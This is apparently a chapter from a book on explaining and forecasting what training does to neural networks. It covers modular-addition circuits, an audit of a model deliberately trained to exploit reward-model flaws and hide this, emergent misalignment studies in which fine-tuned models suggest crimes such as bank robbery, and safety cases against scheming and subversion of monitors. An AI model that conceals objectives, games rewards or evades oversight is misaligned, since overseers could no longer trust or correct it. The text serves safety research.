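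Mechanistic accounts can still yield new predictions. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the general method needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the general method on large datasets and memorising on small ones. The researchers predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that experiments confirmed this "ungrokking" and a partial form of grokking that the account also predicted.

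### Another algorithm for the same sums

A second group soon found that Nanda and colleagues' method was not the only one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. Other networks appeared to use a method they called the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. Its score for an answer is

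|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint then lies near the centre, where all the slices meet. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. Networks avoided this problem by using several circles. With only one circle left in place, a Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

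Two measurements distinguished the methods. The first was how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The Pizza treats its inputs symmetrically, so this similarity should be high. It was 99 per cent in the example Pizza network and 33 per cent in the example Clock network. The second measurement, distance irrelevance, is low if the network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

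Zhong and colleagues could also influence which method a network learned by changing its attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes. Attention makes it easier to multiply values together, which the Clock requires. They gradually replaced ordinary attention with a fixed version. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. This is evidence about why training builds one mechanism rather than another, because the researchers changed the conditions of training and observed the result.

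These comparisons covered only networks that placed the numbers on clean circles. Such networks made up 34 per cent of those with one layer and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Many of the others also got every test sum right. Some arranged the numbers in a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the details of how these networks worked for later study.

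Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and one of their Pizza networks. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the flat disc that the Pizza predicts. They found nearly the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks with the two kinds of attention, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. Their proof assumes that each of these neurons responds to a sum of two waves, one for each input. Their earlier work had found this to be a good approximation.

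The earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes the networks' method more abstractly by comparing it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to all the sets. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

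Part of this dispute is about how much detail an account should include. The two networks can share an abstract algorithm but differ in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues' measurements would still matter to anyone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

### Why training builds these waves

According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), explaining the training process as clearly as the finished algorithm was still an open problem. The difficulty, according to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), is that gradient descent does not have to find waves just because they can solve modular addition. The paper criticises an earlier theory for analysing the weights as waves from the outset, and instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

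*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains which wave each neuron ends up with. The network has two layers and 512 neurons and is trained to add modulo 23, for which there are 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron starts with random weights, which are equivalent to a mixture of waves of all 11 frequencies. During training, a frequency grows faster within a neuron if it starts out strong and its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are nearly aligned. A small early lead grows rapidly until one frequency dominates.

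Anyone who knows the starting weights can therefore predict, before training begins, which frequency a given neuron will probably learn. Someone who knows only how the weights were drawn can still predict that, with enough neurons, every frequency will be learned by some neuron and the errors of individual neurons will largely cancel. The network gets the right answer whichever neurons learn which frequencies, so its overall method has something like an equilibrium explanation, even though each neuron's role depends on chance.

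He and colleagues proved their results for neurons that square their input and start with very small weights, but most of their experiments used a more common kind of neuron. To justify applying the results to those neurons, they replaced the function that each trained neuron applies. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with squaring but fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance, with cubing. This fits their claim that the network's method depends only on the part of the function that treats positive and negative inputs alike. The account is unusually complete, but it covers a task where every possible input and its correct answer are known beforehand.

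### Stages in a small language model

Language models have no such list of correct answers, so researchers have looked for signs that the models' structure is changing. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues trained a small two-layer language model and estimated its local learning coefficient, a measure from singular learning theory of how complex a solution is, throughout training. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off, then tested what the model had learned in each stage.

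The model first learned which word fragments commonly follow which, then learned longer common phrases. It then formed a circuit that continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in a passage, for example, the circuit makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". One part of the circuit records what came before each fragment, and another part uses this to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. A related study also found that the ability to match nested brackets develops later. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that networks learn some patterns in the data earlier and more stably than others.

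Researchers can use the coefficient to detect when something changed without knowing the final mechanism, which they could not do with the progress measures for modular addition. But the coefficient doesn't identify what changed. Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests for that, and other researchers had already described the copying circuit. To find out when a model acquired a goal, researchers could use the coefficient to choose which checkpoints to examine, but they would still need a test for the goal.

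### A search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find an objective that the researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models used to train AI systems. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit, for example by adding features that the documents said would score well. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

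Four teams then looked for the objective, knowing only that the model might have a worrying one. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can often label.

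The result shows that people can sometimes find a hidden objective with enough access, but not which kind of access they need. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, and it was the only team that did. The training data also contained documents that described the flaws, so a team could find the objective partly by reading about it. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents. Three successes with one model do not establish a detection rate for other models, especially one that is better at concealment.

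The exercise also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces hidden objectives, because the researchers planted this one deliberately. Even if auditors found a hidden objective that nobody had planted, and understood exactly how it arose, that single case would not show that training was likely to produce it.

### When several mechanisms fit the evidence

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may not be the only explanation of that behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret what it does, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first,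 several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

A partly wrong account can also look fairly successful. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in the Pizza network, the Clock formula still explained about 75 per cent of the variation in its outputs. How much the Clock formula had missed became clear only in comparison with the Pizza formula, which explained 99 per cent. In a related case, one group proposed a general method for how networks learn to combine operations such as reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues recount that another group reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and reached a different conclusion.

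Nanda and colleagues could test the addition network on all 12,769 pairs, but nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so a circuit that explains its behaviour on a sample may not explain its behaviour on other texts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of a language model's large components were similar across examples of the same task, but that different tasks used largely the same components. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to a task but varied more between examples. A circuit found for "answers honestly when the user is watching" could therefore consist mostly of parts that the model also uses for many other tasks, or cover only the examples that researchers tried.

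Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, made a different criticism in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). She argued that researchers often study a trained model as though somebody had designed it in its final form. An organ may be left over from an earlier stage of evolution and have little present use. Similarly, a structure in a network may have mattered early in training and then lost its function, so researchers who look only at the final network can mistake a leftover for an essential part.

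The Pizza networks may contain such leftovers. Besides its three main circles, the network that Zhong and colleagues studied had three extra ones, each of which did best on the pairs where one of the main circles did worst. The main circles alone got 99.7 per cent of sums right, compared with 16.7 per cent for the extra circles alone. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles compensated for the main ones early in training and that weight decay later made them unimportant. Checking this would require copies of the network saved earlier in training.

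### What would make one account better

One reply to Méloux and colleagues is that an account doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If every account that survives testing predicts that a model will refuse some dangerous request, developers can rely on that prediction without knowing which account is right. If the accounts disagree, developers can look for an experiment to decide between them. "Move right" and "move to the wall" were both good accounts of the CoinRun agent until Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. This reply works only for accounts that somebody has thought of, and only if the experiment is safe to run.

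Another reply is to require an explanation to do more than reproduce the behaviour. In two 2025 papers, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to set standards for mechanistic explanations of networks. Such explanations should describe, step by step, the causes inside the particular model, and make claims that an experiment could show to be false. Among explanations that meet these conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for further virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to explain several things at once. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that they would no longer work if a detail were changed.

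The account of modular addition does well by these standards. Its frequencies are specific, removing any of them harms the network's performance, and the same few steps explain the weights, the outputs and the delayed jump in accuracy. A claim that a language model "has a deceptive circuit" would do badly if almost any later behaviour could be made to fit it. But the standards can conflict, since a simpler account may be less accurate, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Simplicity also depends on the terms used to state the account, since the Clock is short when described in terms of waves but very long when written as a list of weights.

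Ayonrinde and Jaburi see particular promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a minimum level of performance. Running the addition network on every pair would prove its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof that covers the same inputs, though the guarantee will be weaker if the explanation leaves something out. Such a proof applies to inputs that nobody has run, which developers would want for a claim about a model's goal. So far researchers have produced these proofs only for very small networks on tasks with an exact definition of success, which nobody has for pursuing the intended goal.

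## Testing predictions of how training generalises

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave on inputs unlike its training data, but researchers can test an explanation of training by using it to predict what further training will do, then doing that training and checking the result. The best-studied case for these tests is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

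### From insecure code to bank robbery

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Rao, Gong and colleagues note in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that models fine-tuned on matched control data did not give such answers.

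*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment from code to advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, using three random seeds per set, and then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

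Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment and none of the sets of correct answers did, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning by itself was responsible. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it took 75 per cent.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and on how researchers grade it. Wang and colleagues cite another group's experiments, in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying coherent 99 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues' own grader counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, not misaligned. Copies trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these answers than copies trained on subtly wrong advice, which may partly explain why they scored slightly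 lower for misalignment.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It too became broadly misaligned. In supervised fine-tuning, the training answers come from a model instructed to give wrong answers, so their wording might pass on more than the mistakes. Because a reward is only a number, Wang and colleagues suspect that it strengthened something the network already represented.

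### Four explanations

Wang and colleagues propose that this something is a character, or persona. During pretraining, a network is trained on text by and about many kinds of people, and it may learn to imitate them. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then make it more likely to imitate characters who give such advice, including in their other behaviour.

Anthropic's 2026 persona selection model generalises this idea. According to this model, training after pretraining selects one of the characters a network has learned and refines it. The selection can be pictured as Bayesian updating. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a network starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is playing a helpful assistant rather than a villain, and that the villain would write insecure code 50 per cent of the time and the assistant 5 per cent. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of the villain by ten. After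 three such answers, the probability of the villain is about 91 per cent.

A well-meaning but careless programmer might also write insecure code half the time. The training answers would favour that character just as strongly, so the persona explanation, like Mallen's model, still needs a prior. But it can explain why instructions to cheat protected the models in Wichers and colleagues' experiments, since a helpful assistant would also cheat if the user asked.

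Other researchers have proposed explanations that do not mention characters. Fine-tuning might erase safety training, the stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A general tendency to give harmful answers might be easier for gradient descent to learn than a tendency confined to one subject. Or a new way of answering might spread from the training prompts to any prompt that the network represents in a similar way. These explanations can overlap, because an existing character could be the very thing that makes the general tendency easy to learn. They still lead to different predictions:

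| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning strengthens a bad character from pretraining | Activating the character artificially produces the same range of bad answers without any fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning erases safety training | A model that never had safety training changes little, and a model that had it complies with more harmful requests |
| General harmfulness is easier to learn than narrow harmfulness | Different ways of training to the same loss all lead to broad misalignment |
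| New behaviour spreads between similar prompts | The questions most like the training prompts change most |

### Looking for the characters

To test the persona explanation, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to split this activity into 2.1 million features, then picked the 1,000 whose activity on the 44 questions had risen most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the network's activity while it wrote. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

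The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their malicious answers. Several of the other features related to sarcasm. The misaligned versions of o3-mini sometimes named a character in their written reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

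This agrees with the prediction, but the search itself made some agreement likely. Testing 1,000 features and keeping those that cause bad behaviour will probably turn up a few. More impressively, the same features stood out in models trained on quite different subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, caution that talk of personas may describe a high-level correlation without giving a mechanism.

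No single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of misbehaviour, and the pattern varied with the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. The comparison of which features became active used only one seed per dataset.

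Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later studied four models with publicly available weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models' rates of such answers almost back to their original levels. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with those features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

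This is what the persona explanation predicts, but it does not show that the stories created the features, because a feature for villainy would respond to stories about villains wherever it came from. A direct test would be to pretrain two models, one without such stories, and fine-tune both on the same bad advice.

### Whether models lose their safety training

Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning makes models misaligned by removing their safety training. They used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became more misaligned than the ordinary one. If the misalignment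 came from losing safety training, the helpful-only models should not have changed so much.

If fine-tuning erased safety training, misaligned models should also comply with harmful requests more often. Rao and colleagues tested a standard set of such requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. Their model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to harmful requests changed little. Losing safety training would more naturally produce the opposite pattern.

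Some evidence still points to a loss of earlier training in a broader sense. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened bad features and also weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. The helpful-only GPT-4o had also learned to be an assistant, so fine-tuning could weaken that identity too. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers produced a smaller amount. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to evoke a villainous persona, but they might well weaken the habits of a carefully trained assistant.

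If fine-tuning simply returned a model to its state before it became an assistant, its score on each question should match the pretrained model's. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak match. On their two larger sets of questions, with 1,414 and 320 items, the average correlation between the two models' harmlessness scores was about 0.30, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation (0.30² = 0.09).

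### Different routes to the same loss

As evidence that general harmfulness is easier to learn, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that trained narrowly misaligned models but found the general solution more efficient and more stable. A narrow solution can therefore exist even if ordinary training doesn't produce it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get a better-behaved model by changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, some did so with restarts, and others repeatedly raised and lowered them. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss, meaning it had learned the advice better, and better behaviour on other subjects.

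They found no meaningful difference of this kind. The largest gap between such runs shrank as they tested the models on more answers, which suggests that much of the gap came from chance in the testing. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss on the training data fell. To show that one dataset causes more misalignment than another, researchers therefore need to compare models at similar loss, since otherwise one model may simply have fit its training data more closely.

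This result fits the prediction, but it does not rule out a better-aligned solution. All the runs started from the same model and used the same advice. They may have reached the same solution or several solutions with the same fault, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know which. The runs did not test training that penalised bad answers on other subjects.

### Which questions go wrong

Misalignment affects a model's answers to some questions more than others. A fine-tuned model's average harmlessness score can be 99 on one question and 73 on another. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the network's activity before fine-tuning could predict these differences.

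They recorded the activity that each test question produced in the original model and measured how strongly it pointed in each of 150 random directions. For activity *a* and direction *d*, the measurement is (*a* · *d*)². They then fitted a linear formula to predict the fine-tuned model's score on each question from these 150 numbers, and checked it on questions they had left out of the fitting. The formula explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores. If scores typically differ from their average by 10 points, guessing the average every time gives a typical error of 10 points, and the formula would reduce this to between 8.9 and 7.1 points (10 × √0.8 and 10 × √0.5).

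The formula worked for questions the researchers had not used to fit it, but they could fit it only after fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers to other questions. They could not have used it beforehand to predict whether the financial advice would misalign the model at all. The result shows that something about how a model already represents a question affects how badly fine-tuning will disturb its answer.

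Training may generalise from some prompts to others because the original model represents them similarly. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the network's activity in similar directions for training prompts and test questions. By one measure, the shifts were more alike when the representations of the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before training. But the original model's representations can't fully explain the results, because fine-tuning the same model on different datasets can produce clearly different scores on the same question.

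### An effect of answer length

Wang and colleagues had also reported that misalignment was easy to reverse. When they fine-tuned the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code, its misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent after little more than a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Such a quick recovery would make sense if a few good examples were enough to bring back the helpful character.

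Rao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular points during training, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. The first round of risky advice misaligned the model, as expected. Forty examples of safe advice were enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. On their own, these initial results might suggest that the recovery had made the model resistant to further misalignment.

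However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent change in the model's values was therefore partly a response to the length of the answers. They saw similar trends with medical advice, but they used only one base model and did most of the work on one dataset. They did not test GPT-4o, so its quick recovery may have had a different cause. The mismatch in length does not affect their original finding that risky advice misaligned the model, because the misalignment appeared before the model was trained on any safe advice.

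Rao and colleagues also checked a proposed internal sign of misalignment. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a small set of added weights, leaving the original ones fixed, and had seen the added weights change direction abruptly as the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a change at about step 200 of the first round but not in later rounds, so an alarm based on it would have worked only in the first round.

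### A forecast from the training data

A developer would most like to know what a dataset will do before training on it. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an attempt to provide this. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait, by comparing two groups of activity:

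*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Subtracting a multiple of *v* while the model writes suppresses the trait. Researchers can also use *v* to predict how strongly a dataset will push the model towards the trait. They run the training answers and the model's own answers to the same prompts through the original model, and measure how far the activations for each set point along *v*. If the training answers average 3 and the model's own average 1, training should push the model towards the trait. A dataset that averages 1.5 should push it less. This comparison requires no training, so researchers can record the predicted ranking before training either model.

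The toxic persona feature provides a slightly later warning, because the warning appears only after the model has been fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues found that the feature's activity rose clearly when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad. Models trained on those mixtures still scored zero for misalignment, which appeared when more of the examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main test but had become more deceptive.

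In the models Wang and colleagues examined, the feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned ones. They had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so a good result on those nine was expected. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a better test because they were not among the nine, but they answered the same 44 questions. Wang and colleagues call the problem relatively easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had a reliable way to produce it.

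### What a fair test needs

The forecaster has to specify the prediction, and what would count as success, before training starts. A fine-tuned model gives some bad answers and some good ones, so "becomes misaligned" needs a threshold, such as bad answers to more than 5 per cent of a given set of questions. The forecaster also has to choose the grader in advance, or they could decide afterwards whether sarcastic answers count as bad.

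The test should also include behaviours that were not used to build the forecast. A feature selected because it controls malicious answers might be no help in predicting flattery or cheating on tests. Predicting answers to held-out questions of the same type is easier than predicting a new type of behaviour, and it is easier still when the model has already finished training.

A forecast should be compared with a simple baseline. For emergent misalignment, a demanding baseline would be the judgement of a person who reads 20 of the training answers and says whether they look harmful. That person could easily tell Wang and colleagues' correct datasets from the incorrect ones, so a persona vector that did the same would have added little. The upvoted chemistry answers are a more useful case, because a reader would probably have called them harmless. Training loss is another good baseline, because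 misalignment often follows it closely. Rao and colleagues' experience suggests using the length of the answers as a baseline too.

Finally, the test needs repeated runs and a rule for scoring the forecasts. A common choice is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability that a run will show a trait, and *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that run is

(*p* − *o*)².

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a run shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that 7 of 10 runs show the trait. A forecast of 70 per cent for every run scores 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the other three, an average of 0.21. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. A forecast of 90 per cent also averages 0.25, because it scores 0.01 on each of the seven but 0.81 on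 each of the other three.

If the true rate is *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the forecaster's error. It is zero when *p* equals *q*, so nobody can expect to improve their score by exaggerating. The second term is the variation between runs, which remains even for a perfect forecaster who knows only what all the runs have in common. It is 0.21 when the true rate is 70 per cent. A forecaster who could predict each run's outcome from its random seed might score close to zero.

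If a forecast gives a training run a 70 per cent chance of producing a trait, the outcome of any single run is still uncertain, and even the result of a ten-run test depends a good deal on luck. If the true rate is 70 per cent, fewer than six of the ten runs will show the trait about 15 per cent of the time, and a forecast of 50 per cent will then score better than the correct one. Exactly six will show it about 20 per cent of the time, and the two forecasts will then tie.

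Forecasts of rare traits are harder to test. If one run in 100 produces a schemer, the Brier score barely separates a forecast of "never", with an expected score of 0.0100, from the correct forecast, with 0.0099. A logarithmic score would suit safety better, because it would give "never" an infinite penalty as soon as one schemer appeared. But even if every schemer were easy to recognise, a test of ten runs would find none about 90 per cent of the time, and "never" would then score best under either rule.

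None of the studies of emergent misalignment described here meets all these conditions. Wang and colleagues come closest on controls and repetition, and the persona-vector forecast comes closest on timing. The experiments are cheap enough with smaller models that somebody could run the whole test by choosing a few dozen new datasets, publishing the forecasts and baselines, then training ten models on each dataset and scoring the results.

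### Safety cases for training

Developers have begun to propose that they should justify a training run before it goes ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI applies the idea to training itself, but calls it an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

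The proposal's section on alignment training consists mostly of ways to avoid rewarding the wrong thing. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, reports the main measures:

- AI agents and people check the training tasks and remove faulty ones, so that cheating does not earn reward.
- Graders penalise models that try to exploit the test environment.
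- Developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which the run must stop.
- Automated graders cannot see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide things from the people and programs that monitor it.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

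These measures give a safety case good support for a comparative claim. If faulty tasks reward cheating, removing them should make a cheating model less likely, and a developer can check this by training smaller models with and without them. The experiments on mixtures of good and bad data also support comparative claims, but they do not establish a safe level of bad data for a large reinforcement learning run. In one model, the threshold differed threefold between code and health advice, and the toxic persona feature responded at a lower level than either.

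It is much harder to rule an outcome out. Apollo Research, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning an attempt by a model to undermine its developers' means of aligning or controlling it or its successors:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
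2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

A developer can partly establish the claim about incentives by examining the tasks, the graders and the highest-scoring attempts. But showing that training did not reward subversion removes only one reason to expect it. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad car advice can suggest robbing a bank, even though no example in the dataset encouraged bank robbery. A model can also earn full reward honestly while having a different goal, as a schemer would.

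The remaining claims depend on evidence about an existing model, so they can better support a decision to continue a training run or deploy the resulting model than a decision to start a run. They also depend on each other. Good test results are weaker evidence if the model recognises tests, so the case should include a limit on its ability to do so. Finding no subversion attempts in the record is more informative if the monitors would have detected one. A single confirmed attempt proves that the training process can produce a model that attempts subversion.

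OpenAI's later statements are consistent with this limit. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also says that it relies more on monitoring and isolating the model during training, because alignment is less certain then. A developer can use this kind of safety case to argue that harm is unlikely even if the model's goals are bad, so the case does not require a forecast of those goals. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. All of these measure what a model does after some training.

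Checking a stated probability would require a record of earlier forecasts. Before each stage of a run, a developer could write down a forecast, such as a 90 per cent chance that the model will exploit fewer than 2 per cent of a new set of faulty tasks, and score it when the stage ends. Over many runs, outsiders could see whether about nine in ten of the developer's 90 per cent forecasts came true. Large runs are few, so developers would be tempted to make dozens of forecasts about each one. Those forecasts would not be independent tests, because a single change in the model, like the one that led a model trained on bad advice about cars to recommend robbing a bank, could make many of them fail at once.
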